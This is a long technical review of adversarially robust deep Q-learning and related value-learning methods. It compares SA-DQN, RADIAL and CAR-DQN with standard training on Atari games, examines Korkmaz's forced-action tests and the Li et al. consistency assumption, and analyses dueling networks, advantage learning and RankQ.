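Korkmaz defines the penalty using the largest change in any coordinate but uses Euclidean distance in the proof. The outcome here is the same, since the total also falls under the other measure, from −1.400 to −1.556. The final step of the general proof also assumes that the penalty falls by more than λ, which the preceding proposition does not establish. The assumption holds for ε up to about 0.35, which is enough to show that such a case exists.

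### How much the example proves

The theorem compares two sets of weights. It does not show that training ends at the altered weights, or that such problems are typical. It also omits the floor of −*c* in the penalty that Zhang and colleagues published, where *c* is the required lead. When *c* is 1, neither set of weights reaches the floor, so the result is unchanged. When *c* is 0.5, both sets reach it and get the same penalty, so the true weights have the lower total loss because they are more accurate. The altered weights have the lower total loss only if *c* is above about 0.76.

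The proof does not cover the other two methods, and on this example their losses favor the true values:

| Loss | True weights | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN penalty without a stop | −1.517 | −1.685 |
| SA-DQN penalty, stop at a lead of 1 | −1.517 | −1.685 |
| SA-DQN penalty, stop at a lead of 0.5 | −1.000 | −0.994 |
| RADIAL | 0.0001 | 0.0046 |
| CAR-DQN | 0.10 | 0.17 |

These figures weight all six state-action pairs equally and use the published weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for RADIAL's two terms. They show only that Korkmaz's theorem gives no reason to expect RADIAL and CAR-DQN to learn inaccurate values on Atari, not that the values they learn there are accurate.

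The coefficient on SA-DQN's penalty matters too. Korkmaz uses a coefficient of 1, but the Atari agents trained with SA-DQN used one between 0.005 and 0.02. The altered weights lower the penalty by 0.087 per state. With a coefficient of 0.02, this reduces the total loss by 0.0017, less than the 0.0056 that their lower accuracy adds. However, the example understates the problem by assuming that the agent tries every action equally often. With an exploration rate of 0.01, errors on the non-greedy actions hardly count, and lower accuracy adds only about 0.00015. The altered weights then give a lower total loss even with a coefficient of 0.005.

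The lower loss comes entirely from overestimating the best action, and the reversed order contributes nothing. If the values of left and right grow by 10% as before but the value of waiting stays at 0.10, the order remains correct. The penalty is the same as with the altered weights, because right determines it in both cases, and the error term is slightly smaller. The total loss is therefore −1.6860 instead of −1.6853.

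One can also choose the two scaling factors that minimize the total loss. The best action's value then rises to about 2.75 without a stop and to about 1.30 with a stop at a lead of 1. Waiting remains second best in both cases. The example is therefore good evidence that the penalty encourages overestimation, but weak evidence that it encourages reversals. A reversal is more likely when the second-best action is also the more sensitive one, as in the earlier example with values of 10, 9 and 8, or when too little data remains to keep two squeezed values in order.

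In this example, the penalty distorts the values without making any decision safer, because the true weights were already robust. Their greedy action still leads by 0.76 at the worst observation, and no perturbation smaller than about 0.64 could change which action is greedy.

### Does robustness require overestimation?

Korkmaz's first theorem makes the broader claim that accuracy and robustness conflict. It uses a linear network and two states a distance of 1 apart. In the first state, the two actions are worth ε/10 and 0. In the second, they are worth 0.8 and 1, so the second action is best instead of the first. Along the line between the two states, a linear network's estimate of each action's value has to change at a constant rate.

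At ε = 0.05, the true values in the first state are 0.005 and 0. The lines then cross at a distance of only ε/(2 + ε) = 0.024, well within the radius, so no linear network with the correct values is robust. Korkmaz points out that changing the first state's values to 0.8 and 0.7 solves the problem and keeps the right action on top. It also overestimates the best action 160-fold. But there are other solutions:

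| Values in the first state | Largest value error | Distance at which the order flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0 (true) | 0 | 0.024 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.795 | 0.333 |
| 0.005 and −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.344 |
| 0.005 and −0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0.050 |

Lowering the second action's value to −0.1 gives slightly more robustness than Korkmaz's solution, with an eighth of the error and no overestimation. For robustness at ε = 0.05, lowering it to −0.0056 is enough. Some distortion is unavoidable here, but it can be limited to roughly the true gap between the two actions' values, and the agent would have lost only 0.005 by choosing the wrong action.

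Even this much distortion is necessary only because the network is linear. A nonlinear network could match all four values exactly and keep the actions in the same order throughout the neighborhood of the first state. Real networks have other limits that may create a similar conflict, but the theorem does not determine its size.

### The opposing view: the optimal values are already robust

Li and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. Their consistency assumption is that every observation an attacker can substitute for a state has the same best action as that state, judged by the optimal values Q\*. An agent that knows Q\* then picks the right action from any altered observation and performs as well as it would without an attack. No agent can do better under attack than the best agent does without one, so the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack, and robustness would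 not require giving up accuracy.

To prove this, Li and colleagues use a modified target in which the attacker picks the worst altered observation of the next state:

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\hat s'\in B_\varepsilon(s')}Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_b Q(\hat s',b)\big)\right]$$

The agent chooses from the altered observation ŝ′, but the value of its choice depends on the true state s′. If an attack can make the agent take a lower-ranked action, the target uses that action's value. Under the consistency assumption, no attack can do this with Q\*, so the target is the ordinary one. CAR-DQN's actual loss always uses the ordinary target, so its training relies on the assumption.

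Zhang and colleagues had shown that without such an assumption there may be no policy that is best under attack from every state. In their example, the attacker can report any of three states as any other. At γ = 0.99, the ordinary optimal policy has a value of 100 without an attack and 0 under attack, while choosing actions at random has a value of 50 in both cases. The assumption fails here because the best action differs between states that the attacker can report as each other, so the two results are consistent.

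Korkmaz's theorems also do not refute Li and colleagues' result. In the example with left, right and wait, the optimal values are robust, as expected under the consistency assumption, and SA-DQN's penalty causes the problem. In the linear example, the problem arises because the network cannot represent the right values between two states. Li and colleagues' result is about exact optimal values, which no trained Atari network has.

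### How common are near-ties?

The practical disagreement is about how many states break the consistency assumption. Li and colleagues prove that all such states lie within ε of either an exact tie for the best action or a point where Q\* jumps and the best action changes. They regard both as rare in complex tasks, and estimate the volume of these states at around ε^d, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For an 84 by 84 screen, *d* is 7,056, so the volume is practically zero.

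Their proof gives this figure only when Q\* is continuous and the number of tied states is finite. Finiteness is a strong condition, because where the best action changes between neighboring regions and the values change smoothly, the two actions are tied all along the boundary. In two or more dimensions, such a boundary normally contains infinitely many states, and the band around it shrinks in proportion to ε, not ε^d.

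Suppose pixel values are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an attacker can change each one by up to ε = 1/255. If the best action switches when a single pixel passes half brightness, the band of images that the attacker can push across the boundary contains 2/255 of all images, or 0.8%. If the best action switches when the average brightness of 7,056 pixels passes one half, the band contains about 75% of images, because the average has a standard deviation of only 0.0034 and the attacker can shift it by 0.0039. Real game screens are nothing like random pixels, so neither percentage is an estimate for Atari, but high dimension alone does not make near-ties rare.

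Most altered images never occur in the game, so the game's rules do not determine their true values. This supports Li and colleagues' assumption, because one can give an altered image the same best action as the screen it came from. The assumption then fails only if two real screens with different best actions can be altered into the same image, and such pairs may be rare at ε = 1/255.

Near-ties also matter less than one might expect from how many there are. If the true values change by at most *L* per unit of distance, a state within ε of a tie has a true gap of at most 2*L*ε, and the agent loses no more than that by choosing the wrong one of the tied actions. The exceptions are states where the true values jump, such as the moment when a paddle can no longer reach the ball, because the wrong action there can lose much more. But SA-DQN's fixed lead distorts values most where the true gap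 is small, which is where changing the action loses the least value. If true gaps were as small as the average learned gap of 0.04 in Seaquest, a required lead of 1 would be 25 times too large.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, extend the method to PPO, which adjusts a policy directly. They replace the consistency assumption with a restricted attacker, which may use only altered observations that leave the best action unchanged. This restriction makes the optimal policy robust almost by definition, so the argument depends on the claim that the excluded observations are rare. That claim still rests on the ε^d estimate.

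The 2025 paper also bounds the error relative to Q\* that remains after repeatedly applying the modified target in smooth problems. The bound is 2γε/(1 − γ) times a constant that measures how fast rewards and transitions vary. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1/255, this is 0.78 times the constant. Unless the constant is small, the bound is too loose to guarantee the correct ranking of two actions whose true values differ by a few hundredths.

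Li and colleagues support the assumption by noting that CAR-DQN's scores during training on four Atari games are almost the same with and without attacks. The scores would also be similar if attacks often changed the action but the replacements were nearly as good. In Venkatesh and colleagues' grid experiment, an attack changed the standard agent's action in 28% of states and barely lowered its score. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to count how often the action changes and use branching rollouts to measure the true gaps in value in those states.

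## What the tests found in robustly trained agents

The published forced-action tests on robustly trained agents all appear to come from one researcher, Ezgi Korkmaz. In the 2021 workshop study, Korkmaz compared Double DQN with SA-DQN on Atari games. Korkmaz forced only the second-ranked action, a2, and averaged the results over ten episodes. The SA-DQN agents lost more of their score. In BankHeist, the Double DQN agent's performance drop never exceeded 0.55, even when it had to take a2 in a large fraction of states. Korkmaz concluded that standard training gives better estimates for non-greedy actions, and suggested that robust training might also cause overestimation, though the study did not measure this.

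The 2026 ICLR study is broader. Korkmaz again used Double DQN as the standard agent, with prioritized replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often. The robust agents were trained with SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN. Korkmaz also made the agents take their lowest-ranked action, aw, and compared the values the agents gave their greedy actions.

### The second choice costs more than the last

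The table gives the area under each performance drop curve, with its standard error. An area of 0.449 means the agent lost about 45% of the score it could lose, averaged over all forcing fractions.

| Game | Robust, a2 | Robust, aw | Standard, a2 | Standard, aw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.449 ± 0.007 | 0.311 ± 0.011 | 0.191 ± 0.04 | 0.398 ± 0.011 |
| RoadRunner | 0.414 ± 0.015 | 0.345 ± 0.011 | 0.247 ± 0.009 | 0.393 ± 0.002 |
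| Freeway | 0.351 ± 0.009 | 0.241 ± 0.007 | 0.302 ± 0.007 | 0.311 ± 0.010 |

Korkmaz does not say which robust method these areas belong to. It is probably SA-DQN, because the 2026 study repeats the 2021 observation about the limit of 0.55 in BankHeist, which suggests that the two studies share results.

In all three games, the robustly trained agent lost more from taking its second-ranked action (a2) than from taking its lowest-ranked one (aw). The differences are 0.138, 0.069 and 0.110, or roughly 4 to 11 standard errors if the errors are independent. If the ranking were accurate, the agent should lose no more from a single forced a2 than from a single forced aw. In these tests, an agent that could not take its greedy action would have done better with the action it ranked last than with the one it ranked second.

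As expected, the standard agent lost more from aw than from a2 in BankHeist (by 0.207) and RoadRunner (by 0.146). In Freeway the difference was only 0.009, with a standard error of 0.012, so the losses from the two actions were not distinguishable.

General fragility does not explain the pattern, because an agent that recovered badly from any mistake would lose more than the standard agent at both ranks, and the robust agent lost less when forced to take aw. This is clearest in Freeway, whose usual setup has only three actions (up, down and wait), so a2 and aw are the only alternatives to the greedy action. Averaged over the two, the area was 0.30 for the robust agent and 0.31 for the standard one. An average wrong move hurt the two agents about equally, and they differed mainly in how they ranked the wrong moves.

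Repeated forcing is harder to rule out. The earlier corridor example showed that it can reverse the order of the losses even when every value is exact. Korkmaz reports that aw caused a robust agent smaller losses than a2 at every fraction tested, including the small ones, where repetition matters least, but gives no separate figures for small fractions. The study describes forcing a single action as the natural test but reports results only for repeated forcing.

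SA-DQN's penalty is one possible cause, because it can push the value of a good alternative below that of a worse action. A simple check would be to list the actions the network ranked second and last. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, waiting only delays the player, while moving down undoes progress. A network that usually ranked moving down above waiting would probably have them in the wrong order.

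### The same pattern in RADIAL and CAR-DQN

The CAR-DQN agent also lost more than the standard agent when forced to take a2, and less when forced to take aw. Korkmaz reports the same pattern for RADIAL in RoadRunner, where taking a2 had a fairly mild effect on the standard agent but caused a dramatic loss for RADIAL. RADIAL also lost more from a2 in BankHeist, but RoadRunner is the only game with results for aw.

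These results are weaker evidence than the table. Korkmaz published them as curves without areas and compared each robust agent with the standard one, but did not discuss how a2 compares with aw within the RADIAL agent. A robust agent could lose more from a2 than the standard agent does because the true gaps are larger in the states the robust agent visits. The smaller loss from aw makes that explanation less likely in RoadRunner, but there is no such check for RADIAL in BankHeist.

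If the pattern is real for CAR-DQN, Korkmaz's theory cannot be the whole explanation, because it concerns only SA-DQN's penalty. Something the robust agents share may be responsible instead.

Extra training is one possible explanation. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues started every robust agent from the same standard network, which had already trained for 6 million steps, and then trained each agent for another 4.5 million. By the end of CAR-DQN's training, the exploration rate was 0.01. If Korkmaz's robust agents had a similar history, they trained on far more data dominated by greedy actions than a standard agent that stopped at 6 million steps. That alone might have damaged the lower-ranked values. A fair comparison would train the standard agent for the same additional steps with its ordinary loss.

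### Higher values at similar scores

Korkmaz also plotted the value of the greedy action across the game's states. The robustly trained agents assigned this action higher values than the standard agent did, although both kinds of agent earned similar scores. The supplement reports the same result for RADIAL. Korkmaz concludes that robust training causes overestimation.

The conclusion is plausible. If two agents collect the same discounted reward from the same states, the one with higher value estimates must be overestimating unless the other is underestimating. Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN overestimates in nearly every Atari game, so values higher than Double DQN's are probably even less accurate. SA-DQN's penalty may also push up the value of the greedy action.

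However, agents with similar scores can collect different discounted rewards. An agent that earns the same points sooner should have higher values. Comparing each agent's predictions with the discounted reward it collected would show whether the predictions are accurate, without forcing any actions. Korkmaz does not report this comparison.

Even clear overestimation of the greedy action would be weak evidence about the order of the other actions. The forced-action results would still hold if the higher values were accurate.

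Korkmaz also rescaled the values of the greedy action, a2 and aw to fit both kinds of agent on one graph. The robust agent had the wider learned gap. Earlier researchers had suggested that widening the learned gap reduces overestimation, but here the agent with the wider gap also had higher values. Korkmaz argues that training should widen the gap only as far as it can without changing the order of the other actions. This condition is sensible, but Korkmaz does not explain how to find the limit during training, when the true order is unknown.

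### Are the lower-ranked values random?

Korkmaz writes that robust training makes agents "assign random values to the counterfactual actions", meaning the actions the agent did not choose. The areas in the table do not fit this description. If the order below the greedy action were random in every state, a2 and aw would be interchangeable, and forcing either, even repeatedly, would reduce performance equally, apart from noise. But the robust agent's losses from the two actions differ by several standard errors in every game, always in the same direction. Its ranking seems to contain information about the actions, but partly in reverse.

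Only the standard agent's result in Freeway looks like a random order. The two losses there were almost equal, though this could also mean that both wrong moves were about equally harmful to that agent.

The claim that standard training is "inherently counterfactual" overstates the results in the other direction. The standard agent passed a coarse test in two games out of three. BankHeist and RoadRunner have 18 actions in their usual setup, and separating the second-ranked action from the last is much easier than ranking all 18. Passing also does not show that any of the agent's values is close to the true one. In the tandem experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues, two standard networks trained on identical data often disagreed about which action was best, which is a reason to doubt that the values are accurate. It is more accurate to say that standard training separates the second-ranked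 action from the last better than robust training does.

Korkmaz also argues that standard training is aligned with human decision-making and that robust training destroys this alignment. Korkmaz cites brain-imaging research in which a region of the brain compares the values of chosen and unchosen options. But the link to human decisions is an analogy, because nobody in Korkmaz's study played the games or judged the actions, so there is no human ranking to compare with the network's.

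The supplement also states that the promises of certified safety "in fact do not hold". A certificate guarantees only that the greedy action will stay the same under any perturbation within the radius. Forcing the agent to take another action does not test this guarantee, which can hold in every state even if the agent's second-ranked action is poor.

### Three games, and no true values

The main weakness of the evidence is that areas for both ranks are available for only three games. If a coin toss decided the order of the two losses in each game, all three games would show the reversal one time in eight. The standard errors make it unlikely that chance explains the result within a game, but they do not show how often the reversal would occur across the dozens of other Atari games.

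The 2026 study also doesn't report how many episodes or separately trained networks it used. If each method had only one network per game, the standard errors would cover variation between episodes but not between training runs. Variation between training runs can be large. In RoadRunner, Li and colleagues could guarantee an unchanged greedy action in 76% of frames for the CAR-DQN agent in their main comparison, but in 94.7% for CAR-DQN in a separate test.

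Korkmaz did not measure true action values with branching rollouts, so the size of the errors is unknown. The areas also do not show whether robust training makes the ranking of actions less accurate in most states or only in a few important ones.

A further experiment would separate the effect of the ranking from that of the agent's style of play without needing saved states. The standard agent would play every game. In some games the robust network would choose which wrong action to force, and in the others the standard network would choose it. Any difference in score would then come from the two rankings, because the player, its recovery from mistakes and its undisturbed score would be the same.

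As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the tests. The 2021 and 2026 studies share an author, a test and probably some data, so the later study is better read as an extension of the earlier one than as a replication.

### What robust training gains

The drawbacks of robust training have to be weighed against a large benefit. Li and colleagues tested standard and robust agents on four Atari games over 50 episodes, with perturbations of up to 1/255 per pixel. They used two attacks that lower the probability that the agent picks its greedy action. In the table, the first number is the score without an attack and the second is the lower of the two scores under attack.

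| Game | Standard DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 → 0 | 1,236 → 1,232 | 1,342 → 1,342 | 1,350 → 1,347 |
| Freeway | 33.9 → 0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 33.1 → 33.3 | 33.2 → 33.2 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 → 0 | 46,372 → 44,960 | 46,224 → 45,990 | 49,398 → 47,526 |

The attacks reduced the standard agent to the lowest possible score in every game but barely affected the robust agents. RADIAL and CAR-DQN also matched or beat the standard agent's score without attacks, except in Freeway, where they fell slightly short.

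Extra training does not explain this robustness. Li and colleagues also trained agents to minimize the average error within the radius instead of the largest. These agents played well without attacks, but attacks cut their scores to 27 or less in BankHeist and to the minimum in the other three games. A version with squared errors did almost as badly, except in Freeway, where it scored about 22 with or without an attack. It may have learned to move up regardless of traffic, in which case changing the image would not affect its play.

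The agents in the table trained with guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs. A version of SA-DQN that needs less compute searches for the worst observation with a few gradient steps and may miss it. In RoadRunner, that version scored 33,380 undisturbed and 20,482 under attack. Two SA-DQN agents can therefore differ greatly, and their values for lower-ranked actions might differ too.

Guaranteed bounds also make it possible to check robustness without relying on a particular attack. In most games, the greedy action was provably safe from change in at least 97% of frames for SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN. The exceptions were RADIAL in Pong (90%), SA-DQN in RoadRunner (82%) and CAR-DQN in RoadRunner (76%). In frames without this guarantee, a stronger attack might still succeed.

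In continuous control, a robustly trained agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) tested versions of SA and RADIAL that train a policy directly instead of a deep Q-network. On the simulated walking robot Walker2d, the SA agent scored 4,875 undisturbed and 4,833 under an attack designed to change its action as much as possible. An attacker trained to minimize the agent's reward cut the score to 997. The RADIAL agent's score fell from 2,531 to 426 under its worst attack. These agents had no certificates like those of the Atari agents, so losses of this size can't be assumed to apply to the Atari agents, but they show that a high score under a simple attack is weak evidence of robustness.

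Robust training is far better when the disturbance is a small change to the image. But if a fault often removes the greedy action and the agent has to take its next choice, Korkmaz's results favor standard training. A controller that faces both problems needs the robustly trained agent's stability and the standard agent's ranking of actions.

### Disturbances outside the training radius

Robust training protects against small changes to individual pixels, but camera blur, glare and misalignment can change many pixels by much more than 1/255. Li and colleagues acknowledge a 2023 result by Korkmaz that even robustly trained agents are sensitive to changes of this kind, which can be made without knowledge of the network. Their main tests do not include such changes.

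The 2023 comparison gave mixed results. At fixed settings in BankHeist and Pong, most of the changes eliminated nearly all of the score for both standard and robust agents, and blurring hurt SA-DQN less than the standard agent. Standard training had its clearest advantage when the strength of the change varied. A range of brightness shifts ruined the robust agent's performance but had a negligible effect on the standard agent's. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*, Korkmaz draws the general conclusion that standard agents withstand natural changes better. The paper also reports that black-box attacks, which do not use the network's internal details, succeeded against robust agents.

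A poor second choice could contribute to these failures. When a change displaces the greedy action, the agent often takes an action it ranked just below, and the forced-action tests suggest that this reduces a robust agent's performance more than a standard agent's. Korkmaz presents the 2026 results as an explanation of the earlier failures, but none of the studies recorded which actions replaced the greedy one. A large shift in brightness could also distort all the values, and the ranking on the original image would then hardly matter.

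Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the image changes that each network is most sensitive to. For every state in ten episodes, the method calculates the direction in which a small change to the image most quickly weakens the preference for the greedy action. It then extracts the direction that these states have most in common. SA-DQN agents still had shared weak directions, but these were concentrated in different parts of the screen from those of standard agents. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the SA-DQN agents' sensitivity also varied much more from state to state, with sharp spikes.

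Korkmaz standardized the measurements before comparing them, so the spikes do not show that SA-DQN agents are more sensitive on average. The measure also depends on the learned gap. With two actions, it is proportional to 1/(1 + e^gap), which is 0.49 for a gap of 0.04 and 0.05 for a gap of 3. The measure can therefore differ tenfold between two states where the outputs respond equally steeply to the image. If SA-DQN widens the gap in most states but not all, the remaining states will stand out as spikes even if the outputs respond no more steeply there.

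## Training methods that change the values of non-greedy actions

Robust training changes the values of non-greedy actions as a side effect, but other methods change them on purpose, usually to speed up learning or to keep an agent away from overestimated actions. In dueling networks and similar designs, correcting the value of one action also adjusts the values of the other actions in that state, which can make them more accurate. Advantage learning widens the gaps between the values, RankQ trains a network to put actions in a particular order, and conservative Q-learning lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data. Counteractive RL changes which actions the agent tries. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from scores, which depend mainly on the greedy action.

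### Sharing a correction among all the actions

In the earlier example of a stale estimate, the true values of two actions rose by 0.5, but the agent updated only the greedy action's estimate, from 15.02 to 15.52, so the learned gap grew from 0.04 to 0.54. A network could avoid this error if it learned the common part of the values once and applied it to every action.

The dueling network of Wang and colleagues has two output streams. One gives a single number V for the state, and the other gives an advantage A for each of the *n* actions. The network combines them as

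$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+A(s,a)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_b A(s,b)$$

Without the last term, different combinations of outputs from the two streams could produce the same action values. For example, a state value of 15 with advantages of 0.02 and −0.02 gives the same totals as a state value of 10 with advantages of 5.02 and 4.98. Subtracting the average advantage removes this ambiguity and leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

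*An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) introduces regularized dueling Q-learning (RDQ), which drops the last term and instead adds a small penalty to the loss, proportional to V² plus the sum of the squared advantages. Many combinations of V and advantages produce the same action values. The penalty favors the combination with the smallest numbers, which training can probably reach in fewer updates.

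The mean-expansion layer of Nagarajan and colleagues does without a separate stream. The network outputs one number z for each action, and a fixed final step adds *k* times their average to each of them:

$$Q(s,a)=z_a+\frac{k}{n}\sum_b z_b$$

With *k* = 2, the outputs (3, 1) average 2, so the layer adds 4 to each and gives (7, 5). The difference between the actions is still 2. If both outputs rise by 1, to (4, 2), the action values rise by 3, to (10, 8). The network therefore needs fewer updates to make a change that all the actions share. The layer has no weights to learn, and Nagarajan and colleagues normally set *k* to the number of actions.

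Both groups also derive tabular update rules, which can be used to calculate how far the value of an action moves when the agent does not take it. The next table shows the results for the example above, with 18 actions. The agent takes only the greedy action until that action's estimated value reaches the correct 15.52.

| Method | Rise in the second action's estimate | Learned gap (true gap 0.04) |
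|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0 | 0.54 |
| Dueling | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| RDQ, version for tables | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Mean expansion, k = 1 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Mean expansion, k = 18 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

Sharing updates between actions helps here because the whole state became more valuable, but it hurts when only one action's estimate is wrong. In the earlier example where the agent overestimates B at 12, ordinary Q-learning needs only seven visits to rank A above B. With mean expansion and k = 18, every correction to B lowers A's estimate by 95% as much. By the time B's estimate settles at its true value of 8, A's has fallen from 10 to 6.2, so the agent keeps choosing B until it tries A at random.

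Under the table rules, sharing also cannot correct the order of neglected actions. When the agent updates the greedy action, the values of all the others move by the same amount, so Network Y would still rank C above B after any number of such updates, although B is far better. In a deep network, the shared hidden layers also shift the values by different amounts, but nothing in these methods directs those shifts towards the right order.

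### What the tests of value sharing measured

Wang and colleagues checked the values of all actions in a maze of three connected corridors with 70 states, where they could compute the exact values. The agent followed a fixed policy that was optimal except for one random action in 1,000 steps, so non-greedy actions were even scarcer than in a typical Atari agent's data. A dueling network and an ordinary one learned at about the same speed with five actions, but the dueling network had the smaller squared error with 10 or 20.

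This is evidence that sharing makes non-greedy values more accurate. But the added actions all did nothing, so they had identical values, which is the ideal case for sharing. Squared error over all actions is also a weak measure of whether the values rank the actions correctly.

Daley and colleagues measured errors against Q\* in a problem with four states and up to 18 actions. One action brought a reward of 1 and the others −1, and every action led to a random state. Both dueling and RDQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning, with RDQ slightly ahead when there were 18 actions. But at the discount factor of 0.999, the best action is worth 1,000 and all the others 998, so a learner that valued every action at 998 would have almost no error by this measure without identifying the best action. The agent also chose its actions completely at random, so the experiment did not include the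 shortage of data that deep Q-learning creates.

The evidence from Atari concerns scores and greedy values. In the original experiments, the dueling network beat an ordinary network of similar size in 43 of 57 games, including 26 of the 30 games with 18 actions. Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the comparison with current training settings and five training runs per game, and dueling no longer outperformed the ordinary deep Q-network overall. Results varied widely between games. The dueling network averaged about 46,000 points in Up'n Down, compared with 10,600 for the ordinary network, but 0 in Venture, where the ordinary network averaged 1,209. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the advantage may have depended on older optimizers and loss functions, though they did not tune the methods extensively enough to be sure.

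The mean-expansion layer improved the ordinary network. Scores were scaled to human performance in each game, and the middle half of the results were averaged. On this average, the network with the layer needed just under 20 million steps to match the best result the ordinary network achieved in 50 million. RDQ did even better, but it needs the extra stream and the penalty. Daley and colleagues had earlier found that RDQ beat both ordinary and dueling networks in all five MinAtar games.

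Nagarajan and colleagues also found that the layer reduced overestimation in all 57 games. However, the agent took only 0.1% random actions during these measurements, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the values they checked belonged to a non-greedy action. The values of non-greedy actions plausibly improved too, because all the actions share the same average, but the measurements do not show this.

The learned gap grew relative to the average action value in a large majority of games. However, the layer also lowered the values considerably, which raises this ratio even if the gap does not change. For example, a gap of 0.04 is 0.27% of an average value of 15, but 0.4% of an average value of 10. The result therefore does not show that the network distinguished the actions more accurately, or even that the absolute gap widened.

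Little is known about how these networks respond to disturbances. Wang and colleagues state that a separate advantage stream makes the network robust to small amounts of noise that would otherwise reorder the actions, but they did not test this, and noise in the advantage stream can still reorder them. The Atari agents of Nagarajan and colleagues scored well with sticky actions, but they had also trained with them. Their scores therefore do not show whether they would choose well among the remaining actions if the greedy one became unavailable.

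### Advantage learning lowers values to widen the gap

Value sharing tries to estimate the ordinary action values faster. Advantage learning, which Leemon Baird proposed in the 1990s, deliberately learns different ones. In the version of Bellemare and colleagues, the target for an action is

$$\text{ordinary target}-\alpha\,\big[\max_b Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here α is a constant with 0 ≤ α < 1, not the learning rate. The greedy action's target does not change, because the bracketed term is zero for that action. Every other action's target falls by α times the current gap between its value and the greedy action's value. The lower estimate then widens that gap, so the next target is lower again.

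The process ends when the estimate equals its own target. If V\* is the value of the best action, solving for that point gives

$$Q(s,a)=V^*(s)-\frac{V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)}{1-\alpha}$$

Every action's distance from the best is therefore divided by 1 − α. At α = 0.9, it becomes ten times as large.

| Action | True value | Learned value, α = 0.5 | Learned value, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
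| B | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8 |
| C | 2 | −6 | −70 |

At α = 0.9, the gap is 2 instead of 0.2, but B's value is 1.8 too low and C's is 72 too low. In a game with no negative rewards, C's value would be lower than any possible return. The order is still right, so an agent that could no longer choose A would correctly choose B. But the maximin rule compares values across possible states, so these exaggerated losses could lead an agent using it to reject an action with a small true risk.

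Bellemare and colleagues proved that a whole family of such changes preserves the best action. The altered target must satisfy two conditions:

- It is never above the ordinary target.
- It is never below the ordinary target by more than α times the action's current distance from the top, with α less than 1.

If the learner stores its values exactly, for instance in a table, the highest value in each state converges to the true one, at least one best action keeps that highest value, and every worse action stays below it. The learned gap between the best action and any other is at least as large as the true gap.

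The theorem does not guarantee that the other actions stay in the correct order. Bellemare and colleagues describe a "lazy" rule that satisfies both conditions but updates an estimate only when this could affect the greedy choice. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and two others are worth 9.8 and 9. At α = 0.9, the lazy rule can leave the estimate for the 9.8 action at 8.5 and the estimate for the 9 action at 9 forever, which reverses their order.

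Another member of the family, the consistent Bellman operator, assumes that an agent that returns to the same state will repeat the action that brought it back. In the earlier corridor example, moving right is worth 9.61, waiting 9.51 and moving left 9.41. Waiting always leads back to the same state, so the operator gives it the value of waiting forever, which is 0. Moving left keeps its value of 9.41 and becomes the second choice. This ranking is an error when judged by Q\*, but it is the better one for an agent whose motor has jammed.

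A wider gap helps when the network doesn't fit its targets exactly. If its estimates miss their targets by up to 0.5, they can easily reverse a gap of 0.2 but not a gap of 2. This probably explains why Schaul and colleagues saw the greedy action change less often with advantage learning. But widening the gap doesn't correct errors in the targets themselves. If the ordinary target for B is always 0.3 too high, the formula above magnifies that error tenfold along with the gap, and B ends up 1 above A instead of 0.1 above it.

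The wider gap does not in itself protect against altered observations either. Exact advantage learning has the same greedy action as Q\* in every state, so an altered observation changes the greedy action under both or neither. The gap is ten times as wide, but when the observation moves towards a state with a different best action, it also shrinks ten times as fast. Any added robustness in a deep network has to come from smaller errors relative to the gap or from a smoother network.

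Bellemare and colleagues trained agents on Atari games for 100 million frames with sticky actions. Advantage learning did significantly better than an ordinary deep Q-network in 37 of 60 games and worse in one. A variant that favors repeating actions did better in 35 and worse in one. Here too, the agents faced the same disturbance in training and testing.

They also compared the learned values along one episode of Space Invaders. Advantage learning gave wider gaps and lower, more realistic values for the greedy action. They did not compare the non-greedy values with returns. According to the formula, those values should be too low even when training succeeds.

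### RankQ trains the order directly

*RankQ* (2026) adds comparisons between actions to the loss. It is designed for robots with continuous commands that first learn from recorded attempts and then continue with their own experience. Each recorded attempt either succeeded or failed. For each action from a successful attempt, *RankQ* constructs four alternatives:

- the same action with a little random noise,
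- the same action with twice that noise,
- a random action,
- an action recorded in some other state.

The loss asks the network to value the successful action above all four. It also asks for the slightly noisy action to rank above the very noisy one, and for the very noisy one to rank above the random one. In failed attempts, it asks only that the recorded action rank above a random one. Each comparison adds

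$$\log\left(1+e^{\,Q(s,\text{worse})-Q(s,\text{better})}\right)$$

The comparison loss is 0.13 if the better action leads by 2, 0.69 if the two are tied, and 2.13 if the better action trails by 2. Its pressure therefore fades once the order is right, whereas SA-DQN's penalty pushes equally hard until the greedy action leads by a fixed amount. Training also keeps the ordinary Q-learning loss, which can correct an order that conflicts with the rewards.

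RankQ's comparisons rely on an action being better the closer it is to a successful one, which is often but not always true. If steering 30 degrees left clears an obstacle, steering 15 degrees left may hit it, while steering 30 degrees right may also clear it. RankQ would then tend to teach the network to value the left turn that hits the obstacle above the right turn that clears it.

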